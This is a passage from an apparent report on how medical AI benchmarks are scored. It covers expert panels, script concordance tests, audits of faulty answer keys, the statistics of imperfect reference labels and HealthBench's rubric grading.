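In the NOHARM consultations, primary care physicians wrote to specialists with questions they couldn't answer themselves, and specialists then rated the possible answers. Because specialists know more than generalists about these questions, they can still tell good advice from bad when models outperform generalists, as the leading models did in the NOHARM team's randomized study of 101 generalist physicians.

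But a panel of specialists only raises the limit to what the specialists know. Once a model knows as much as they do, it can earn nearly full marks, and knowing more can only lower its score. Suppose a recent trial found that a popular drug harms patients with a certain kidney disease, but none of the three raters has read it, and they rate the drug 8. A model that has read the trial and advises against the drug loses the credit that a less informed model gets for recommending it.

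Designers can respond by recruiting more specialized doctors. For the man with the torn aorta, they could replace the emergency physicians with heart surgeons, and the heart surgeons with the few who often operate on people with Loeys-Dietz syndrome. Each step costs more and leaves fewer people to choose from, until nobody is left to check the most specialized experts. Those experts have often trained in the same places, too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their ratings came from specialists at academic medical centers. If such centers share a habit that doesn't help patients, three raters can all endorse it.

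The list of actions sets a second limit. Eight language models wrote it, the newest from 2025, and precision counts only recommendations that match something on the list. A better model might suggest a treatment that none of the eight included, and its score would be the same whether the treatment was helpful or dangerous. Adding models' new suggestions to the list would solve this part of the problem, but the panel would still have to rate them.

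Specialists who had not rated the actions could answer the same consultations. Their average score would show roughly where the panel's own level lies on the scale, and so how much room for improvement is left. The physicians in the randomized study were all generalists, so their scores cannot show this.

### Script concordance: credit for agreeing with the panel

The script concordance test, long used in medical schools, keeps the full spread of expert opinion. It gives the student a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds one new fact. The student rates how the new fact affects that diagnosis or treatment on a five-point scale. For a diagnosis, the scale runs from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

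Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe the usual scoring. Panelists take the test alone, and each possible answer then earns:

credit = panelists who chose this answer ÷ panelists who chose the most popular answer

Here is an invented item for a panel of ten emergency physicians. A 41-year-old man has sudden chest pain that has moved into his back, and you are considering a torn aorta. You then find a split uvula.

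| Answer | Panelists who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| −1, less likely | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 0, no change | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +1, more likely | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +2, much more likely | 0 | 0 |

Most of the panel see the uvula as a harmless oddity. Suppose a geneticist with records of thousands of such patients could show that it makes a tear much more likely in a man of this age with this pain. The correct answer would then be +2, but it would earn no marks. A model that ignored the clue would get full marks, and one that drew the wrong conclusion from it would get 0.17.

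A larger panel might include someone who knows about the syndrome, but the test's guidelines make that less likely. Fournier and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 physicians with broad experience of the field, and advise against including experts from narrow parts of it. This is sensible for testing whether students reason like the profession they want to join, but poorly suited to testing a model that may know things most of the profession does not.

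Small panels also limit how finely answers can be scored. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency room cases that borrows the format, used three emergency physicians because of the expertise and work involved. With three panelists, the usual formula can score an answer only 0, 0.5 or 1. If all three choose different answers, each of those answers earns full marks.

A score of 100% requires giving the panel's most popular answer on every item, so no one should expect it. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 77 for specialists, 71 for residents (doctors in specialist training) and 52 for medical students. A model could beat the specialists without knowing more medicine if it guessed the most popular answer more reliably than any one specialist gives it. Educators still disagree about the scoring, and *Validation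 of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) notes that the competing methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

SCT-Bench, which McCoy and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, applies the test to language models. Its preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten sets of examinations and the results of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (those who have finished their training). The published version covers ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The models that write out their reasoning matched or beat the students on several examinations, but not the senior residents or attending physicians.

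These models did far worse here than on multiple-choice questions. They chose the ends of the scale too often and often treated a new fact as relevant when it should have changed nothing, which McCoy and colleagues call overconfidence. This is the most likely explanation for the low scores of models that did worse than experienced doctors overall, but the scoring cannot prove it. A model that answers +2 when most of the panel says +1 may instead be judging the strength of the evidence more accurately. Designers could separate the two explanations by using findings for which published studies report how much the finding shifts the odds of a disease.

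All of these models are from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The format is also narrow. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the format tests how a model updates a belief and cannot be used to score how a free-text reply handles uncertainty.

### Correcting an answer key

Panels and examination writers make mistakes, and strong models now often expose them. If several good models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key is worth rechecking, and some errors are obvious immediately. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a question about which nerve is involved in chewing. The key named the ninth cranial nerve, which serves taste and swallowing, instead of the fifth. A question from another benchmark depended on a picture that the text version had left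 out.

Less obvious cases need three steps. First, a model or a person flags the suspicious items. Experts then answer those items without seeing the old answer or the model's. Finally, someone revises the key, and the benchmark's makers rescore every model against it. The blind step matters most, because a reviewer who has just read a persuasive argument for one answer can no longer check it independently.

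Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical risk scores whose reference answers proved unreliable. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each of the 1,047 test items five times, showing it the original answer and its derivation. For 279 items, at least four of the five checks found a fault. A physician reviewed seven of these and agreed with the model each time, but he had read its criticism first.

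In the second step, the same model worked out each answer again from only the patient's notes and the question. The researchers accepted a new answer if at least four of five runs agreed within a small tolerance. Of the 887 new answers they accepted, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%. For another 66, the new answer was that the score could not be computed from the notes. The other 160 items were left unresolved, so the number of faulty answers may be higher.

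The original answers were wrong for several reasons. GPT-4, which had extracted the data for them, seems to have mistaken one patient's hemoglobin value for albumin. A piece of code counted part of a coma score twice. One question asked for a correction that applies when blood sugar is high, but the patient's was low. The right answer there is to decline to give a number, and the revised key gives credit for doing so.

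In the third step, the physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed scores, and their answers replaced the model's. When a physician's answer showed that a scoring rule had been consistently misread, the team also corrected similar items that no physician had seen. Only one physician worked on each item, so the audit could not measure how often two physicians would have disagreed.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audited the same benchmark by checking the code for all 55 medical calculators against the original publications, guidelines or standard reference pages. This can be more efficient than checking individual items, because one mistake in a formula affects every answer that depends on it.

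Wrong answer keys also harm models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in the same way, except that they used the old answers to reward one copy and the new answers to reward the other. On the 50 items that physicians had recalculated, the copy trained on the old answers averaged 38.4% late in training, and the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%. The gap was bound to be large because these were the most disputed items. On related tests, the gap was about one percentage point.

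The most thorough audit of a human-written answer key covers MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had at least three US physicians answer every question in the test set and assess the key. They then repeatedly drew committees of three from these physicians and counted how often the committees rejected a question. When rejection required unanimity, 3.8% of questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had a wrong key and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer.

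Google's Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the original test and 91.8% without the rejected questions. When two votes out of three were enough to reject a question, the committees excluded up to 20.9% of the test, and the model's score rose to 92.9%. Both versions used the same opinions from the same physicians, so the change in voting rule alone nearly tripled the number of rejected questions. Some of the additional rejected questions were probably difficult rather than flawed.

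### Why the answers a model got right need review too

Reviewing only the items that a model got wrong is a shortcut that can raise the model's score but never lower it, because the model gains a point whenever the reference answer turns out to be mistaken.

Suppose a model matches the key on 80 of 100 items, and the key is wrong on ten. On five of the ten, the model gave the right answer and lost the point. On one, the model and the key were wrong in different ways. On the other four, the model gave the same wrong answer as the key and earned a point that it did not deserve. Reviewers who look only at the 20 failures will find the first five and raise the score to 85. Reviewers who look at everything will also take away the four undeserved points, which leaves 81. In general:

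true score = reported score + share of items where the model is right and the key is wrong − share where both give the same wrong answer

A review of the answers marked wrong finds errors in the key where the model disagreed with it, but misses those where the model gave the same wrong answer. Such matches are not necessarily rare, because models learn from the same textbooks as the people who write keys, and they may have seen the key itself in training.

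The shortcut also distorts comparisons. Suppose a second model also scored 80, but among the ten faulty items it gave the key's wrong answer on the five where the first model was right, and the right answer on the four where the first model was wrong. Reviewing only the items the first model failed lowers the second model's score to 75, and it seems ten points behind. After a full review, it scores 79 and the gap is two points.

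Reviewers' mistakes also push the model's score up, because a reviewer looking at a failed answer can wrongly award a point but has none to take away.

Reviewing failures can still help explain why a model fails. In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025), two medical students reviewed a random sample of disagreements between a model's labels and the reference labels, and they could rule that the reference was wrong. This showed which of the model's apparent errors in the sample were real, but it could not reveal mistakes that the model and the reference shared.

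Questions chosen because a model failed them can't be used to estimate the quality of a whole answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) picked 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which a version of GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Clinicians then answered them after seeing the model's answers but not the key. The second-highest rate of agreement with the key was only 57.1%. Some questions may have been too hard for the clinicians, and some answers in the key may have been wrong. The clinicians had also trained under British standards, while the questions assume American ones. When Saab and colleagues checked the whole test set, they found probable errors in the key for only 2.9% of the questions.

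If a full review is too expensive, reviewers can correct much of the bias by checking a random sample of the items that the model got right. In the example with 80 correct items, they could check all 20 failures and 20 of the 80 successes. Each success they check stands for four, so they should subtract about four points from the model's score for each undeserved point they find. A sample that small gives only a rough correction, but checking no successes would mean assuming that the model deserved all 80 points.

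## How expert disagreement and error distort scores

Mistakes that reviewers don't recognize stay in the answer key and affect every score. The distortion depends on how often the panel is wrong and whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Scoring against a panel that makes mistakes

Take a yes/no task, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the model is right, and *r* the share in which the panel's reference answer is right. The model earns a point whenever its answer matches the reference answer. That happens when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Suppose the errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to be wrong where the panel is wrong than anywhere else. Then:

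measured accuracy = *m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*)

If the panel is right in 90% of cases, a perfect model scores 90% because it loses a point for each of the panel's mistakes. A physician who is right in 85% of cases, and whose errors are independent of the panel's, scores 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 78%. A model that makes the same mistakes as the panel and no others scores 100%.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
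|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 90% |
| Physician with independent errors | 85% | 78% |
| Model that copies the panel's every mistake | 90% | 100% |

If the panel's errors are independent, it behaves like the unreliable grader described earlier, with *s* = *r* and *f* = 1 − *r*. Gaps between scores are multiplied by 2*r* − 1, which is 0.8 here, so the perfect model's lead over the physician shrinks from 15 points to 12. The ranking stays the same as long as the panel is right more than half the time.

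Someone who knows *r* can run the calculation backwards:

*m* = (measured accuracy − (1 − *r*)) ÷ (2*r* − 1)

A measured accuracy of 86% against a panel that is right 90% of the time implies a true accuracy of 95%. If the panel is actually right 95% of the time, the same score implies a true accuracy of only 90%, so the correction is no better than the estimate of the panel's accuracy, *r*. The correction can also expose a false assumption by producing an impossible result, such as a true accuracy of 105% for a model that scores 94% against the 90% panel. Apart from luck in a small sample, a model can score above the panel's accuracy only if the panel also makes more than half of the model's mistakes.

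Shared errors can reverse a ranking well before that point. Suppose one model is right in 95% of cases and its errors are independent of the panel's, so it scores 86%. A second model is right in 90% of cases. If its errors were also independent, it would be wrong together with the panel in 1 case out of 100 and would score 82%. If it is wrong together with the panel in 4 cases out of 100, it scores 88% and ranks above the more accurate model. An overlap of this size is plausible because language models learn medicine largely from what physicians write.

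A score is much less informative about true accuracy if nobody knows how many errors the model and the panel share. In the earlier example of an 86% score against the 90% panel, if the model shares none of the panel's mistakes, ten of its 14 lost points come from the panel's errors and its true accuracy is 96%. If it shares all of them, it is wrong on those ten points as well as the 14 it lost, and its true accuracy is 76%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a similar calculation by Chen and colleagues. When experts reproduce a reference answer only 70% of the time, a model's agreement with it can range from 40% to 100%. Agreement between a model and a panel that are each right 70% of the time would have the same range.

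Instead of overall accuracy, doctors often want sensitivity, the share of ill patients that a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. Errors in the reference labels can distort these two figures far more than they distort accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the panel classifies 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy correctly. It will label 180 patients as ill, of whom 90 are ill and 90 are healthy. Of those 180, a perfect model flags only the 90 who are ill, so its measured sensitivity is 50%, although its measured accuracy is still 90%.

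Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formula for independent errors. With *p* as the share of patients who are ill:

measured sensitivity = [*p* × model's sensitivity × panel's sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − model's specificity) × (1 − panel's specificity)] ÷ share of patients the panel calls ill

For any test better than chance, errors in the reference test that are independent of the test's own errors can lower its measured sensitivity and specificity but provably never raise them. If the two tests tend to err on the same patients, the shared errors raise both figures, sometimes above their true values. This can happen even when neither test's result influences the other, for example when both detect severe disease more easily than mild disease.

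Subtil and colleagues also examine discrepant analysis, which applies a further test only to patients on whom the new test and the reference disagree. The equivalent for a benchmark is reviewing only the answers a model got wrong. Critics say discrepant analysis overstates accuracy in most situations, and the US Food and Drug Administration calls it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Subtil and colleagues still find it preferable to the alternatives in some scenarios.

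### Scores at different levels of agreement

The formulas so far use one value of *r* for a whole benchmark, but a panel is more reliable on some cases than on others. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the panel's votes to separate cases by how much the experts agree. It takes the majority's answer as the reference answer and assumes that another expert, answering independently, would choose it as often as the panelists did. If 60% of the panelists chose it, another expert has a 60% chance of matching it, so the expert's expected score on cases with that rate of agreement is also 60%.

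The score then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. An expert at 60% agreement has about a 0.0016% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100, while an expert at 90% agreement has about a 99% chance. Scores on small tests are much less predictable. With only ten cases, an expert at 60% agreement gets eight or more right 17% of the time, and someone guessing at random does so 5% of the time.

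A low score for physicians may therefore result from the choice of cases and be weak evidence about their competence. Disputed cases also make weak and strong performers look alike, because when the panel splits almost evenly, an expert can expect to match the majority only about half the time, the same rate as a coin flip.

Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had voted on whether each image showed various findings, and three others served as a comparison. On average, the three matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% of the time when they split three to two. The table gives the accuracy of the three radiologists and then of a model, with the number of images in brackets.

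| Finding and model | Panel split 3 to 2 | Panel split 4 to 1 | Panel unanimous | All 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices such as tubes, Gemini 3 | 67%, 62% (50) | 90%, 77% (105) | 98%, 72% (345) | 93%, 72% |
| Lung opacity, Gemini 3 | 62%, 59% (106) | 83%, 82% (125) | 96%, 89% (269) | 86%, 81% |
| Enlarged heart, Gemini 3 | 66%, 63% (142) | 79%, 72% (196) | 98%, 91% (162) | 81%, 75% |
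| Collapsed lung tissue, GPT-5.1 | 60%, 54% (130) | 73%, 74% (140) | 91%, 93% (230) | 78%, 77% |

For support devices, the radiologists outscored the model by five points on the most disputed images and by 26 on the unanimous ones. A benchmark made up mostly of disputed images would have hidden most of the model's weakness.

The researchers' most striking example, the detection of enlarged hearts, is weaker evidence. Gemini 3's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only two points below the radiologists' over all images (0.66 against 0.68), but 35 points below on the unanimous ones (0.35 against 0.70). However, only six of those 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart. The reported rates imply that Gemini found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms, so a few images account for much of the difference. The gap in accuracy was six points over all images and seven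 on the unanimous ones.

On unanimous images, GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate than the radiologists at detecting collapsed lung tissue. But it missed 41% of the positive images, compared with 12% for the radiologists. Its accuracy was high because most of the images were negative.

Elangovan and colleagues also divided about 200,000 German breast screening examinations by whether the two readers agreed. They had no separate comparison physician, so they used one of the original readers' answers, picked at random, as the physician's. This answer automatically scored 100% on the examinations where the readers agreed, which is one reason to keep comparison physicians off the panel.

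They advise reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%, a threshold they describe as a rule of thumb. They also advise giving the number of cases, the number of votes per case and the share of positive cases at each level. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which examines 11 automatic scorers for a safety check during surgery, gives another reason to separate the scores. The scorers that were better overall at telling safe from unsafe cases wrongly confirmed more of the disputed cases and fewer of the clear ones. Overall performance correlated strongly with errors on disputed cases, at 0.89, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92.

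Unanimous cases give cleaner comparisons because the majority label is more likely to be right. Suppose five radiologists are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, and a finding is present as often as it is absent. The majority is right in 80% of cases when they split three to two, 98.5% when they split four to one, and 99.9% when they are unanimous. The factor 2*r* − 1 therefore rises from 0.6 for three-to-two splits to almost 1 for unanimous cases.

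Cases on which all the experts agree tend to be easy, so a model that knows more than the panel has little chance to outperform it on them. Disputed cases offer more chance, but their reference answers are the least reliable, and a model that agrees with a correct minority is marked wrong.

### Estimating physicians' accuracy from their agreement

How often physicians agree with each other sets an upper limit on how accurate they can be, even if no case has a confirmed diagnosis. Let *a* be the accuracy of two equally good physicians with independent errors. Both are right in *a*² of cases. They agree at least that often, because they may also give the same wrong answer. So:

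*a* ≤ √(pairwise agreement)

If two equally accurate physicians err independently and agree in 82% of cases, each is right in at most about 90.6% of them. On a yes/no task, their rate of agreement is exactly *a*² + (1 − *a*)², where *a* is each physician's accuracy. An agreement of 82% then implies an accuracy of either 90% or 10%, because two physicians who are usually wrong also give the same answer most of the time. Agreement can therefore be used to estimate accuracy only if the physicians are better than chance.

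*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) turns this limit into a test of whether a model outperforms people. The paper extends it to groups whose members differ in accuracy by averaging the agreement over all pairs. It also shows that the limit holds even when people's errors are not independent, as long as one person being right does not make another less likely to be right.

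They then add a lower limit for the model's accuracy, which is how often it matches the majority's answer. This requires a second assumption, that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. If the model's lower limit is above the people's upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average person in the group. A further formula gives a confidence level for this conclusion, taking into account the number of cases.

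Suppose five physicians are each right in 80% of yes/no cases, with independent errors. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, so their average accuracy is at most √0.68, or 82.5%. The majority answer is right in 94.2% of cases, so a perfect model agrees with it 94.2% of the time. The model passes the test because this is above 82.5%. The test doesn't require confirmed diagnoses.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on 100 images of coloured shapes for which they knew the true counts. Ten online workers judged which colour or shape was most common in each image. Both assumptions held. A strong image-recognition model passed the test for colours once more than four workers had judged them, and for shapes once more than six had.

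They also applied the test to existing language benchmarks, where the truth was unknown. On 10,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, people's average accuracy was at most about 88%, and the best model's was at least 91.9%. The test gave more than 99.9% confidence that the model was better. On a smaller set of film reviews, the leading model also did better than people, but the confidence was only 47% to 62%, depending on the method.

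None of these tasks was medical, and the assumptions fit medicine less well. Some cases are hard for every physician, so errors cluster. The votes on lung opacity in the Stanford X-rays show this. If each radiologist had been right 88% of the time on every image, about 53% of the images would have produced a unanimous vote, close to the actual 54%. But only 11% would have split the panel three to two, while 21% actually did, so a single level of difficulty cannot explain both figures.

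This clustering raises the agreement between physicians, which raises the upper limit on their accuracy and makes the test harder for a model to pass. Shared training between the physicians and the model is a bigger problem because it breaks the assumption behind the lower limit on the model's accuracy. In the version published in 2023, Xu and colleagues call that assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. But a model that has learned the physicians' mistakes does worse than random guessing on the cases where they are wrong.

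Suppose five physicians answer the same 100 yes/no cases. All five are right in 90 cases. In the other ten, three follow an outdated rule from their training and two answer correctly. The average physician is right in 94 cases. Two physicians agree in 94% of cases on average, so the upper limit is √0.94, or about 97%. A model that learned the outdated rule from the same textbooks matches the majority in all 100 cases and passes the test, although it is right in only 90, fewer than the average physician. A perfect model fails because it matches the majority in only 90 cases.

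Researchers can look for shared errors by comparing how often two people disagree with how often they would disagree if their errors were independent. On a yes/no task, two people with independent errors and error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ should disagree in *e*₁(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₁) of cases. Two physicians who are each wrong 10% of the time should therefore disagree in 18% of cases. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applies this formula to ten experts who compared candidate materials. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less than independent errors would predict. The researchers counted a vote as an error when it went against a computed score, so the result suggests that the experts shared a criterion, which may or may not have been mistaken. Experts can also err together because some choices are harder than others, so the researchers compared them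 only on choices of similar difficulty.

Benchmark makers could run the same check on a model and a panel by measuring error rates on cases with confirmed diagnoses. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend collecting a small set of true answers where possible, to test whether the assumptions hold.

### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. In each judgment, a physician decided whether a reply met one criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of these cases.

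Nearly all the cases had two graders, so the physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time. By the square-root rule, the average physician was right in at most 88% of judgments, assuming each criterion was either met or not. Chance explains much of the agreement, because physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two graders who did so at random would agree in about 65% of cases. Corrected for chance, the agreement (kappa) was roughly 0.36, where 1 is perfect.

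A statistical model divided the variance of the judgments, a measure of how much they differ, among the physician, the criterion and everything else. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4%, so few graders were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

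The 81.8% is only what the statistical model left unexplained, because the model had no separate term for the case. It includes real differences between good and bad replies, which both physicians may have recognised and which, judging by the rate of disagreement, make up roughly a quarter of it. It also includes each physician's own inconsistency, which cannot be measured from these data because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined the same breast biopsies after some time. For biopsies with atypical cells, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

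Replacing a few unusual graders would not reduce disagreement much. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often graders disagreed about their cases.

Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had labelled the type of uncertainty in the conversation.

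| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

A patient who asks whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning their kidney disease creates the kind of uncertainty in the last row. One physician may assume the patient is healthy, while another may expect the reply to include a question about other conditions. Physicians can agree much more easily about a question that medicine has not settled, perhaps because they only have to check whether the reply acknowledges the uncertainty. If so, their agreement doesn't show that they know the answer.

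When a benchmark isn't testing whether a model asks for missing details, its makers could reduce disagreement by adding them to the case before physicians grade the replies. This would solve only part of the problem, because the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

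A score can account for remaining disagreement among experts, for example by using a set of probabilities instead of a single reference answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this for skin conditions in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. Each expert gave a list of possible diagnoses. Such lists are usually reduced to one answer, but Stutz and colleagues used them to estimate how probable each condition was. Because these estimates are uncertain, the researchers drew many plausible sets of probabilities, scored the model against each set, and reported the average and the spread.

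In a simplified example, three of five dermatologists think a rash is psoriasis and two think it is eczema. A conventional benchmark gives a model full credit for psoriasis and none for eczema. A probabilistic reference answer would instead give it about 0.6 for psoriasis and 0.4 for eczema. Stutz and colleagues found that a large part of their dataset was uncertain in this way, and that the conventional method severely overestimated performance. This is consistent with the finding that independent errors lower a score, because the effect depends on how often the model agrees with the majority. A model that usually agrees gets full credit for answers that may be wrong, and a more accurate model loses credit whenever it correctly disagrees.

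Another approach compares the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, propose two such measures, Relative Precision and Recall of Algorithmic Diagnostics (RPAD and RRAD). In their stricter form, both are ratios:

relative score = average agreement between model and experts ÷ average agreement between experts

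RPAD counts how many of the diagnoses on two lists match, and RRAD counts how many cases have at least one match. A value above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. A more lenient form divides the model's agreement with its closest expert by the agreement between the two experts who differ most. A model can pass that version by being less of an outlier than the most unusual physician. Six of the eight models tested passed on both measures.

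Seven resident physicians and the eight models each gave up to three diagnoses for 360 medical dialogues. DeepSeek-V3 scored best in the stricter form, with an RPAD of 1.15 for its first diagnosis and an RRAD of 1.16 for its list of three. A trained program decided which diagnoses matched. It was 98% accurate on a test set, but Kopanichuk and colleagues list pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis as an example of a match, and these are different diseases.

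In half of the dialogues, an expert played a patient with a disease chosen in advance. Checking the diagnoses against those diseases would have shown whether DeepSeek-V3 was right more often than the physicians. The relative measures show only that it was closer to the average physician than the physicians were to one another.

In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues make a similar comparison using disagreement, and report that their models exceeded even the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. *Learn2Agree* (2021) likewise treats an agreement ratio above 1 as better performance than the average annotator's. Both claims go further than an agreement ratio can support, as the example of the five physicians who are each right 80% of the time shows. The next table compares three test-takers: a perfect model, a model that always gives the panel's majority answer, and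 a sixth physician who is as good as the others.

| | True accuracy | Matches the majority | Average credit by share of votes | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 94.2% | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Model that gives the majority's answer | 94.2% | 100% | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Sixth physician | 80% | 76.5% | 0.68 | 1.00 |

All three measures correctly rank both models above the physician. They also rank the copy of the panel above the perfect model, because a model maximizes its agreement with a group by predicting the group's votes. So when errors are independent, these scores can show that a model is better than the average physician, but not that it is better than the panel's combined answer.

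Latent class models, another method that Subtil and colleagues examine, come closer. They treat the true answer as unknown and estimate everyone's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, with the model as one more participant. On a yes/no task with independent errors, any two participants with accuracies *m* and *a* satisfy:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*m* − 1) × (2*a* − 1)

The physicians agree with each other 68% of the time, which gives *a* = 80%. The perfect model agrees with each of them 80% of the time, which gives *m* = 100%, so this method does show that the model is better than the panel. The copying model agrees with each physician 81.4% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 102%. This is impossible, and is a sign that the model's errors are not independent.

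Agreement with physicians can fail to show which of two models is more accurate. Suppose everyone is right in 80 of 100 cases, and each physician is as likely to be wrong as right in the other 20. One model is right in all 100 cases, and another is right only in the 80 easy ones. On average, both models agree with each physician in 90 cases, so every method based on how often models and physicians agree gives the two models the same result. Assumptions about how the errors are related do not solve the problem because, as Subtil and colleagues note from earlier work, different assumptions can fit the same data equally well and give different accuracies.

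Only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish these two models, and it must come from the 20 hard cases, because both models are right in all the easy ones. If pathology or follow-up confirmed the diagnosis in even five of the hard cases, one model would be right in all five and the other in none.

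## Rubrics for open-ended answers

In the calculations so far, each answer is either right or wrong, as with a diagnosis. But a page of advice to a patient can be mostly right and still contain an error. A rubric replaces the hard question of whether the advice is good with a list of smaller yes-or-no questions for the grader.

In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman writes that she slipped in her kitchen yesterday and hit her head. She has a mild headache and asks what she can take for it. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, and last week she started the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a bladder infection. Her case has this rubric:

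| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department today | +10 |
| Explains that warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely | +5 |
| Recommends paracetamol for the headache | +3 |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | +2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin, which make bleeding more likely | −8 |

The usual formula is:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total of the positive points

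One answer advises her to go to an emergency department today, explains the danger of warfarin and recommends paracetamol. It earns 18 of 20 points, or 90%. Another recommends ibuprofen, rest, and seeing a doctor if she starts vomiting. It earns two points and loses eight, for a score of −30%. Many benchmarks raise negative scores to zero, which would give this dangerous answer the same score as a blank answer.

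A grader needs little medical knowledge to see whether an answer recommends ibuprofen. The medical judgment went into the rubric beforehand, in the choice of criteria and points. An answer that meets every positive criterion except the emergency visit scores 50% here. If the visit were worth four points instead of ten, the same answer would score 71%.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench applied this method on a large scale in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it. Its 5,000 conversations are between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes for the conversations, including emergency referrals and global health.

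Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a conversation averages about 11 criteria. Physicians wrote most criteria to apply to only one conversation. Another 34 are general criteria that physicians agreed on in advance and attached to a conversation when at least two-thirds of the reviewing clinicians considered them relevant. These make up 14% of all criteria in use. GPT-4.1 judges separately whether an answer meets each criterion.

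The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes two smaller versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations on which most models did badly, and HealthBench Consensus uses only the criteria that physicians validated most strongly. OpenAI also reports how good a model's least helpful answer is, since one bad answer can outweigh many good ones.

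At the launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, xAI's Grok 3 54%, Google's Gemini 2.5 52% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 32%. In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues reported scores on a sample of 500 conversations. Although o3 was by then more than a year old, it scored 61%, ahead of the 2026 model Kimi K3 at 53%. The typical o3 answer was almost twice as long as Kimi K3's (492 tokens against 266). A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so the gap may reflect length as much as medical ability.

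Scores from different sources may also come from different judges. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's public version of the test, uses the small model GPT-4o mini as its judge by default.

### Choosing cases that models find hard

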